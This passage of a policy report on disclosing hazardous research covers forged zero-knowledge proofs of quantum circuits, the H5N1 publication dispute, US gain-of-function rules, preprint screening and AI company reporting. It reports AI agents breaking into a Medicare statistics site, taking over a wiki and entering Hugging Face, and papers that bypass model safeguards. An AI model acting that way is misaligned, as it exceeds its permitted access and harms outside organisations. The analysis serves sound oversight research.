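The proof covered less than the headline claim. The full attack uses Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for breaking this kind of cryptography that repeatedly adds pairs of points on the elliptic curve. Google's program took a secret circuit for a single addition, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs and checked each answer. It also counted the circuit's qubits, total operations and Toffoli gates, the steps that largely determine the running time. The proof shows that the circuit passed every test and that these counts stayed within published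 limits.

Passing 9,024 random tests is strong evidence that the circuit works. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 1 in 8,300 chance (0.999⁹⁰²⁴) of passing them all, and Shor's algorithm can tolerate rare failures. Readers can also roughly check the step from one addition to the full attack. The attack needs 28 additions of 2.1 million Toffoli gates each, or about 59 million gates, which is within the 70 million that Google gave for its faster version. The proof doesn't cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, because that figure depends on assumptions about how well future hardware will correct errors.

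### A forged proof and an independent copy

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits, the security firm that had built the smart-lock proof in 2021, announced a proof that appeared to beat Google's but was deliberately fake. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had found flaws in Google's checking program. One flaw left resource-intensive steps out of the count, and another allowed the circuit to take shortcuts that are impossible on a quantum computer. The fake proof claimed a circuit with no Toffoli gates and passed Google's own verification.

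Google fixed the program and its proof, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claims. But for two weeks, running the official check could not have distinguished a genuine proof from a forged one. According to Trail of Bits, the method moves trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. The firm found the flaws only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions. If a team kept its checker secret, readers would have to trust the team completely.

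On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published his own circuits, with working code. According to figures in PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), they had nearly the same number of qubits as Google's and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
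| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Forged proof | 1,164 | 0 (really about 6 million) |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |

Schrottenloher had a good source of hints in an earlier paper by Google's team. The most demanding part of the calculation is a multiplication, and that paper, though about a different algorithm, described the team's new way of multiplying. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could combine the two and did not expect the secret to last the year. A team that plans to hide a method therefore has to check what its earlier papers reveal, and may have to delay later papers that use the same technique.

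### Gidney's case for open publication

After Schrottenloher's paper, Gidney concluded that Google should simply have published the circuits, for three reasons. First, announcing a secret solution attracts attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could draw a hundred times as many people to the problem. Google's paper had already led someone to start setting up a public contest to find better circuits. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten if they want the secret.

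Open publication would also have brought the attention and the encouragement. They make a secret more likely to leak, so withholding is less useful, but they don't make it worse than publishing everything. Complete silence might have drawn attention too. In 1940 physicists abroad noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and Soviet scientists soon worked out why, according to BioEd Online. Open publication would, however, remove the danger to the person who holds the secret. That danger would be slight for Google's circuits, which nobody can run yet, but serious for a method that works today.

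Google's strongest argument was that defenders needed numbers they could trust. The proof supplied these, except during the two weeks when the checker had a known flaw, but the circuits would have supplied them more directly. The argument for hiding the circuits was weaker. Attackers can't use them until someone builds a large enough quantum computer, which Gidney thinks is possible but unlikely within years. A two-month delay therefore barely helped defenders, and Gidney seems right that Google should have published them.

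His conclusion may not hold for a flaw that attackers can exploit immediately. Vendors take about four months to fix a typical reported flaw, so keeping the method secret for two months would cover half of that time. A finder could use the proof to show a doubtful vendor or the public that the flaw is real, then publish the details after the patch. Trail of Bits similarly argues that a proof can show people why they should patch but can't replace eventual disclosure.

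Google's proof worked as a way to claim priority. Schrottenloher's circuits needed slightly fewer resources to run and were fully public, yet PostQuantum described them as a reproduction of Google's, and Gidney congratulated him on being the first to match them. Google's fame may have helped, since Hill and Stein found that well-known laboratories keep more of the credit. Schrottenloher does have an advantage from now on, because other researchers can build on his circuits and cite them.

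### Which AI safety findings could use a proof

A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement and a program that can check it. Software flaws meet both conditions, as in the smart lock case. For most other findings about AI, the proof would leave out an important part of the claim.

| Finding | What a proof could show | What readers would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-found software flaw | A secret input makes this program misbehave | That the proof software has no flaw |
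| A jailbreak of a downloadable model | A secret prompt makes this exact model give an answer that passes a stated test | That the test recognises harmful answers |
| Gaps in DNA screening | Secret sequences get past this screening program | That the sequences would produce working toxins |
| A trial of whether a model helps novices do harm | The reported average follows from a secret set of data | That the data are real, the participants were novices and the trial was fair |

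This kind of proof is most tempting for jailbreaks, because the finder could prove that a safeguard fails without releasing the prompt. But it would take a lot of computation. A model with 10 billion parameters performs about 20 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes, so an answer of 500 words or word parts takes about 10 trillion. By comparison, Google's 9,024 tests of a 17-million-step circuit took about 150 billion steps in total, and each step was much simpler. Someone who finds a flaw in a hosted model would also need the company's help, because the proof requires the model's weights.

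Even then, a program would have to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. Maple and colleagues found that AI judges make mistakes, and a finder could search for a prompt whose harmless answer the judge labels harmful, instead of one that makes the model give a harmful answer. A proof would confirm the judge's verdict without revealing the answer, so such mistakes would be harder to notice.

This method cannot prove that a model helps novices do harm, because no program can check from a data file whether the researchers recruited real beginners or invented the results. Researchers could still use a hash commitment to fix their trial plan before the trial starts, then reveal the plan afterwards to show that they had not changed the measure of success to suit the results. To confirm the recruitment and the results themselves, readers need an outsider who has seen the evidence.

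A proof also has to reveal the claim it proves. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could not have proved that they had broken a particular algorithm without naming it. But each company could have published a hash of its first internal report on the day it wrote the report. Revealing the hashed reports after the migration would show which company was first, without either having to disclose anything early.

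### Private repositories and credit

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, draws lessons for AI companies from biology, computer security and nuclear technology. It suggests a modern version of the sealed letter, in which companies store hazardous findings in private repositories that record the date of each entry.

If a company ran its own repository, outsiders would have to trust its dates, as they do with Anthropic's ledger. Publishing a hash of each entry straight away would solve that. Staff at an independent repository could also read the entries, which a hash doesn't allow. If they noticed that three teams had deposited the same result, they would know that secrecy was unlikely to last and could put the teams in touch before one of them published alone. But a repository of readable entries would also attract thieves, as FLARE-AI's designers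 feared.

The Protein Data Bank already works much like this, though for a different purpose, and lets depositors withhold structures for up to one year. A similar fixed release date would have kept Halban and Kowarski's papers from sitting in a safe for decades. For hazardous findings, a date for compulsory review would be safer than automatic release.

The protein archive also offers the best evidence on whether a dated deposit protects a scientist's credit. Every losing team in the races Hill and Stein studied had one, yet the losers still received about a fifth fewer citations on average than the winners. A hash commitment would probably protect credit no better, since it provides the same kind of evidence in a less familiar form. It would help most in a close race, where a team needs to show that it did not copy.

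Conference reviewers would have limited use for an early commitment. ICLR's rule on concurrent work depends on when the rival's paper came out, so a team that finished a year earlier but did not publish gets no extra time. A reviewer could consider the commitment when judging originality, but if it was posted under the authors' names, it would identify them in a review meant to be anonymous.

Hiring committees have little evidence of a finding's quality while it is secret. A hash doesn't reveal the finding, and a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the applicant has something that passes a test. Trail of Bits points out that the papers researchers later cite are usually those with clear methods that others can repeat and improve. Seaborg and McMillan could wait five years because they eventually published in full and had a discovery worth a Nobel Prize. A doctoral student applying for jobs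 before the result can be published would need a respected person who has read it, such as a supervisor or a repository's reviewer, to tell the committee in confidence how good it is.

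## Review by journals, conferences, preprint servers and funders

Authors choose whether to use redaction, managed access and hash commitments. Funders, preprint servers, journals and conferences can sometimes overrule them, but most see the work late. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment before anyone does it, while a preprint server can only decline to post a finished paper. By the time a journal or conference rejects a paper, its authors have often already posted it online.

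### The dispute over H5N1 bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might evolve to spread easily between people. Two teams with US government funding altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

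Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press covered the story heavily. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

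US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The government had set up the board after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and its members had security clearance. The board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that in December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish only after removing key details. The journals and both teams agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government first produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

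In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication at the end of a World Health Organization meeting. The board then looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

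The revised papers persuaded the board that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp there was also a practical reason: nobody had a good way to pass the details to the right people in other countries, and "no agency was willing to take it on". When *Science* accepted managed access for the Paraphrase Project in 2025, a nonprofit had offered to run it.

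The review also came too late to do much. The experiments were finished, and anyone who followed the news knew that such a virus was possible. The board could still affect only the publication of the method, which both teams had already written up. The teams probably lost little credit by waiting, since both had public claims to the discovery months before their papers came out.

Other well-known reviews have ended the same way. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists disputed papers on the 1918 flu virus, another bird flu and horsepox, all of which editors or advisers eventually decided to publish. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it. These cases suggest that late review seldom stops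 authors who are determined to publish. They don't prove that it never works, because a paper that an editor quietly talked its authors out of publishing would not have become well known.

### US rules since 2012

At the end of March 2012 the US government moved the review to an earlier stage with a policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), biology's official term for work that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to look for proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might have any of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. If the researchers could not manage the risk, the agency could ask them to redact their papers, or it could classify the work or refuse to fund it. Epstein notes that this policy would have caught the H5N1 experiments when the two teams first proposed them.

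In 2013, officials added a stricter review for experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. These experiments needed approval from above the funding agency, and one condition was that the virus could also arise in nature. After a series of accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for some experiments on flu and coronaviruses. The health department lifted the pause on its own funding in December 2017 and introduced a new framework for reviewing any work that might create a pandemic pathogen.

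In the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects under that framework. It approved two with changes, funded the safer part of a third and refused the fourth. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety staff, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless this explains the gap, most of the research the framework was meant to cover never reached the reviewers.

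In May 2024 the White House merged these rules into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for revising or replacing the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the order targeted experiments that make pathogens more dangerous.

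The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. For work that might turn into it, there are several checks before any money is paid:

- The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal falls under the policy.
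- A committee at the researcher's institution helps to assess the risks and plan how to control them.
- An independent national body reviews the proposal, if possible within 90 days.

Researchers who find that their work has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

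Journals have much weaker obligations under the policy. They "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" giving risky papers a stricter review than usual. Authors have to describe their precautions only if the journal advises them to identify such work. The policy's strongest controls therefore apply before the research starts.

Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept affected projects paused until the agency, the main US funder of medical research, set its own requirements. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported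 Gain-of-Function Research*.

Little of this policy applies to AI research. The ban does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The ban would not have applied to the Paraphrase Project, which was done entirely on computers. A White House group will monitor how AI and biology are being combined. Studies of jailbreaks and hacking agents are outside the policy because it covers only the life sciences.

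### What preprint servers look for

Preprint servers could in theory catch hazardous papers from any field and any country. For *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) read the public rules of three servers and found large differences:

| Server | What its public rules said about dangerous research in 2022 |
|---|---|
| medRxiv (medicine) | Staff screened for material that could endanger patients or the public, including dual-use research |
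| bioRxiv (biology) | Staff screened for health and biosecurity risks, but the rules did not define them |
| arXiv (physics, computing and other fields) | The description of moderation did not mention dual-use research, safety or security |

The rules also left room for judgment. medRxiv had rejected work on pathogens that could cause pandemics, but began accepting such work on the COVID-19 virus because scientists needed it quickly. Smith and Sandbrink found several papers on engineering viruses on bioRxiv, which suggested its standard was fairly permissive. Most AI safety preprints go to arXiv, the server with no stated check for misuse.

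Smith and Sandbrink argue that preprints can take away journals' role as gatekeepers. Researchers gain prestige from publishing in a particular journal but not from using a particular preprint server, so they have little reason to choose a server that might refuse their paper. Smith and Sandbrink know of at least one paper that bioRxiv declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv.

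One proposal is for preprint servers to coordinate, which should be easier than coordinating journals because there are only a few large servers. If one server flagged a paper as possibly dangerous, the others would agree not to post it until it had passed peer review.

Suppose there are five servers, each with an independent 80% chance of recognising a hazardous paper and refusing it. If the authors try one server after another, the chance that at least one accepts the paper is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five honour the first refusal, the chance falls to 20%. A mistaken refusal would also apply at all five, but only until peer reviewers had cleared the paper. Authors could still post the paper on a personal website, which no agreement among servers would cover.

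### Screening preprints with a language model

Preprint servers receive too many papers for specialists to read them all. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could pick out the ones that need a closer look. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official lists, such as the names of dangerous pathogens, which narrowed the set to 2,361 papers.

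They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria. Twelve came from official categories of risky research, and Sharma and colleagues devised the other five, which covered details such as quantities and production methods. The model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on each criterion three times. It flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

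These 232 papers may not be dangerous. The model had only their titles and abstracts, which rarely contain the details an attacker would need, and no experts checked its judgments on a large scale. In an older study that Holtcamp describes, NIH researchers screened 734 descriptions of laboratory projects and flagged 1.6% of them, or about 12. On closer review, they found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public.

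The scores were also only moderately consistent. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, on 8 of the 17 criteria. It did not reach 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, on any of them. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were correct.

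The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. Both averages were well above those for randomly chosen papers that the keyword search had not selected, so the method separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones. But a preprint server that switched models might flag far fewer papers even if the research had not changed.

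The method may still be useful for choosing which preprints people should read. If the remaining keyword matches resembled the 1,000 that GPT-4.1 scored, the method would flag about 550 papers in all, or 1% of the two years' preprints. That is about five a week, which a small team of specialists could handle. The server would have to keep its list of flagged papers private, because attackers could use it to find papers to misuse.

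### Ethics rules at security conferences

Computer security conferences have begun to make ethics a condition of acceptance. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the 2026 rules of six of them. In the table, "Sometimes" means that the conference encourages an item or requires it only in certain cases.

| What authors must include | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | EuroS&P | AsiaCCS |
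|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate ethics section | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Benefits and harms | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps to reduce harm | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Possible misuse | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |

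All six conferences can reject a paper that breaks their rules. USENIX Security asks for the most, requiring authors to identify who could be affected, weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and either reduce each risk or list it as unresolved. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS have only a sentence or two on ethics, so authors must guess what will satisfy the reviewers.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has the disclosure rule mentioned earlier and has also had authors write statements about the broader impact of their work. Happe and Cito cite an audit of those statements as a sign that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harm.

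### What papers on hacking agents report

Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced an AI agent that can break into computer systems with little or no human help. Such agents are meant for testing a system's defences with the owner's permission, but anyone who has a copy of one can use it to attack someone else's system.

| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
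|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment, such as an isolated network | 91% |
| That others could misuse the agent | 57% |
| At least one concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Public release of the source code | 39% |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 17% |
| Telling the model's provider about the bypass | 0% |

Happe and Cito counted a step as concrete if the authors had reported a flaw or bypass to people who could fix it, restricted access to the agent for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. General advice, such as keeping systems well secured, did not count. Including it raises the share from 15% to 33%.

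Nine papers described bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a routine part of building an agent rather than a finding to report. By contrast, the only paper that found a new flaw in ordinary software disclosed it to the vendor. Three other papers mentioned warning a provider about dangerous abilities seen in a model.

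The audit was based only on the text of the papers, so authors who contacted a provider privately but didn't mention it would count as not having done so. Many authors also had less to disclose than readers might infer from the figures, because most of the agents used attacks that defenders already knew about.

Peer review does not seem to have made much difference. Of the 54 papers, 35 came from a database of published work and 19 were found only as preprints. The preprints did worse on only one measure, whether the authors considered how better models would change the risk. They released code or prompts more often (68% compared with 40%). None of the differences was statistically significant in such a small sample.

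Most of the 54 papers were written before the 2026 rules, when few conferences asked about ethics. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require. More papers will presumably include one, but Happe and Cito doubt that this will reduce misuse. Authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing the possible harm, so Happe and Cito want conferences to ask what authors did to prevent that harm and what risk remains.

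### Whether outside review can work

Many reviewers do not know enough to judge how a paper might be misused. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that 32 journal editors called in 2003 for new procedures for reviewing security-sensitive papers. Yet in a later survey described by Holtcamp, only 12 of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use research, and one editor seemed to think that such a policy meant using two methods of peer review.

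Specialists can help journals judge the risk of misuse. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that editors send risky papers to a biosecurity expert at the same time as the usual reviewers, much as they might consult a statistician. However, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers was made up of experts with security clearance, and it still reversed its recommendation within four months. Adding reviewers also increases the number of people who could leak the finding, and some of them may be working on the same problem as the authors.

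Rejecting a paper doesn't remove its preprint, and can even do harm if the reviewers would have persuaded the authors to add advice for defenders. But a conference can still influence authors who know its rules before they post anything. For example, it could accept papers on bypassing a model's safeguards only if the authors showed that they had told the provider at least 30 days before posting a preprint. A student who needed the publication would have a strong reason to comply. Many providers still have no proper channel for such reports, which would make the rule hard to follow, so the conference would have to accept proof of a reasonable attempt.

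Reviewing a project before it starts avoids the problem of preprints, because there is nothing to post yet. Funders can do this, as can journals that offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and methods in advance. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan and interpret the result reasonably. Smith and Sandbrink propose adding a biosecurity review at that stage.

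Registered reports could also make it easier for researchers to hold back a result while a vendor prepares a fix. A team with a guaranteed place in a good journal would avoid most of the penalty that Hill and Stein measured for coming second.

Registered reports suit studies that test a definite hypothesis, but much hazardous research is exploratory. Early review can also be slow compared with AI research. Anthropic's model needed about 60 hours to find and check the attack on HAWK, while the new US review body has 90 days to consider a proposal. A team waiting for approval can be scooped, just as it can during an embargo.

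For AI research, approving a whole programme of tests once and agreeing in advance what to do if one succeeds would probably be more practical. The US rule that researchers must stop and report an unexpected danger within 24 hours offers a model. For example, a team testing whether AI can break widely used ciphers could decide before it starts which result would make it pause, whom it would tell and who would have to approve a paper.

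A university or public funder could make such a plan a condition of its support. AI companies pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites, so funders, journals and conferences have little power over them.

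## How AI companies and government testers decide what to report

AI companies decide for themselves what to publish, and they have choices that academics lack. An academic who finds that a model is dangerous can hold back the paper, but the model stays in use. A company can also hold back the model or limit it to certain customers. It loses less by publishing late, too, because it can profit from a discovery without public credit.

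Companies have a commercial reason to announce their models' dangerous abilities quickly and to delay announcing failures. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model, while an admission that it broke into someone's computer can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It withheld the larger versions at first because it feared they would be misused.

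Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, told The Verge that this put academics at a big disadvantage, because most of them could not afford the computing power to rebuild the model, while a government that wanted to spread propaganda could. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. He argued that people who produce fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so fluent machine-written text would not help them much. Rao also blamed OpenAI for briefing journalists under an embargo, which he thought had led them to repeat its version of events.

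Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the warning was about increasingly capable text generators in general. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished them more clearly from GPT-2, but defended its caution because nobody could undo a full release.

When OpenAI released the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with Rao's view that the danger was small, but also with the staged release having prevented misuse. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, where it could monitor users and cut them off. This was safer than releasing the weights, and it also let the company charge for access.

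The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had already adopted a stricter policy. From November 2018, it kept its research private unless it explicitly decided to publish. It had no product to protect, but outsiders had even less information to judge its reasons for secrecy.

### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay.

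The case for the restriction rested on how much better the model was at turning flaws into attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had also asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. A general release would therefore have helped people who could not have built such attacks themselves. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most from these models eventually, but think attackers could gain more at first if companies release them carelessly.

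Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found because maintainers had not yet patched them. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published hash commitments to the withheld findings.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and David Lie supported the restriction as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but complained that Anthropic had shown the public only a "highlight reel". In particular, outsiders could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the model had already filtered out reports it classified as doubtful.

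False alarms were a smaller problem than Schneier feared. Many of the flaws were memory-handling errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and outside firms later confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The severity ratings were less reliable, since maintainers later rated far fewer of the flaws high or critical than Claude had. An author that reports only the verdicts of contractors it pays leaves out the maintainers, who are best placed to disagree.

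Some critics doubted the whole announcement. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggested that Mythos might be little more than its predecessor tuned for a few tests, and argued for ignoring almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can check it. An outside government tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had already found continued improvement on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Privacy Guides Community (2026), in *Anthropic is testing ‘Mythos,’ its ‘most powerful AI model ever’*, quoted this result as evidence that Mythos was not a "game changer". But the number of verified flaws partners later found shows that the hacking ability was real, even if Anthropic's publicity was dramatic.

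Schneier wanted companies to publish overall performance figures and to fund access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices. Anthropic could have published a false-alarm rate in April without waiting for patches, because the figure would not have revealed where any flaw was. Wider access carries more risk, but it would have reduced Anthropic's power to decide alone which parts of the world's infrastructure got help first.

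### Whether partners could share their findings

Anthropic's agreements with its partners initially included confidentiality terms. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to the company that a hospital or utility with access to the model should be free to warn smaller organisations that used similar software. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). In the same letter, he asked OpenAI and other companies with similar programmes to allow sharing too.

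Anthropic replied that Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. It explained that partners had asked for confidentiality before they would share sensitive findings, and that they worried about attackers targeting them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their involvement. They could also share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms.

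This mattered most to organisations outside the programme. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now pass findings to regional and community banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Cloudflare's security chief soon published an account of the model's ability to combine several minor flaws into one serious exploit. OpenAI had meanwhile announced a more open programme, Daybreak, which let anyone apply to have their code scanned.

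Partners had good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but the original terms were too broad because they also stopped partners from warning others who had the same flaw. The new terms gave partners more freedom to claim credit than Anthropic gives people who report biological jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, which partly met Schneier's request.

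### What system cards disclose

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so the launch date determines when the card's findings come out. A finding about an unreleased model may have to wait. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often held back findings about misalignment (behaviour a model's developers did not intend) until it could collect several or add them to a new model's system card.

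Companies also report different kinds of evidence in their cards. In its card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. In its card for GPT-5 three months later, OpenAI relied mainly on the model's scores on biology questions. As a precaution, it treated the model as highly capable in biology, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

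The trial comes closer to measuring the actual danger, because a model can answer questions well without helping a beginner much. But both companies withheld most of the test material and answers, partly to avoid helping attackers. Readers therefore got only the overall results and an outline of the method, so they could not recalculate the scores.

Evidence of a model's hacking ability may be spread over several documents. The Mythos Preview card drew criticism for its thin evidence, but a separate post by Carlini and colleagues that day described specific flaws and a comparison with an earlier model. A short list in the card linking each claim to its evidence would have helped.

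Companies can also misreport outside researchers' work in their system cards. A day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. Anthropic listed both changes openly, but readers could compare its summary with the original only because Eleos had its own report.

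### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It read some non-public files but, according to OpenAI, no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what happened next.

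OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, which runs the site, until 10 September. By then, nearly twelve weeks had passed since the breach, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That could justify delaying a public report, which might have contained errors or helped others attack the site. It is a weak reason for not telling the agency privately, because the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and others could have found it too. OpenAI could have sent a warning in August and added the details later.

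The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first saw the email almost 36 hours later. Staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed it in late September. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted that the company's procedures were not good enough.

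### OpenAI's new reporting rules

OpenAI also stayed silent about an incident in which a group of its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story in September (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. But when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI followed its normal procedure for security incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI therefore determined whether the public heard about an incident by choosing how to classify it.

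On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases. Any employee can flag an incident for investigation, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no time limit for complex cases.

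The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting an outside organisation go on the slowest track, where OpenAI promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible". Slower publication makes sense because the organisation may need time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. But the framework would be stronger with a separate, short deadline for telling the affected organisation, which OpenAI could meet even if the investigation took months.

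### The UK institute's July test

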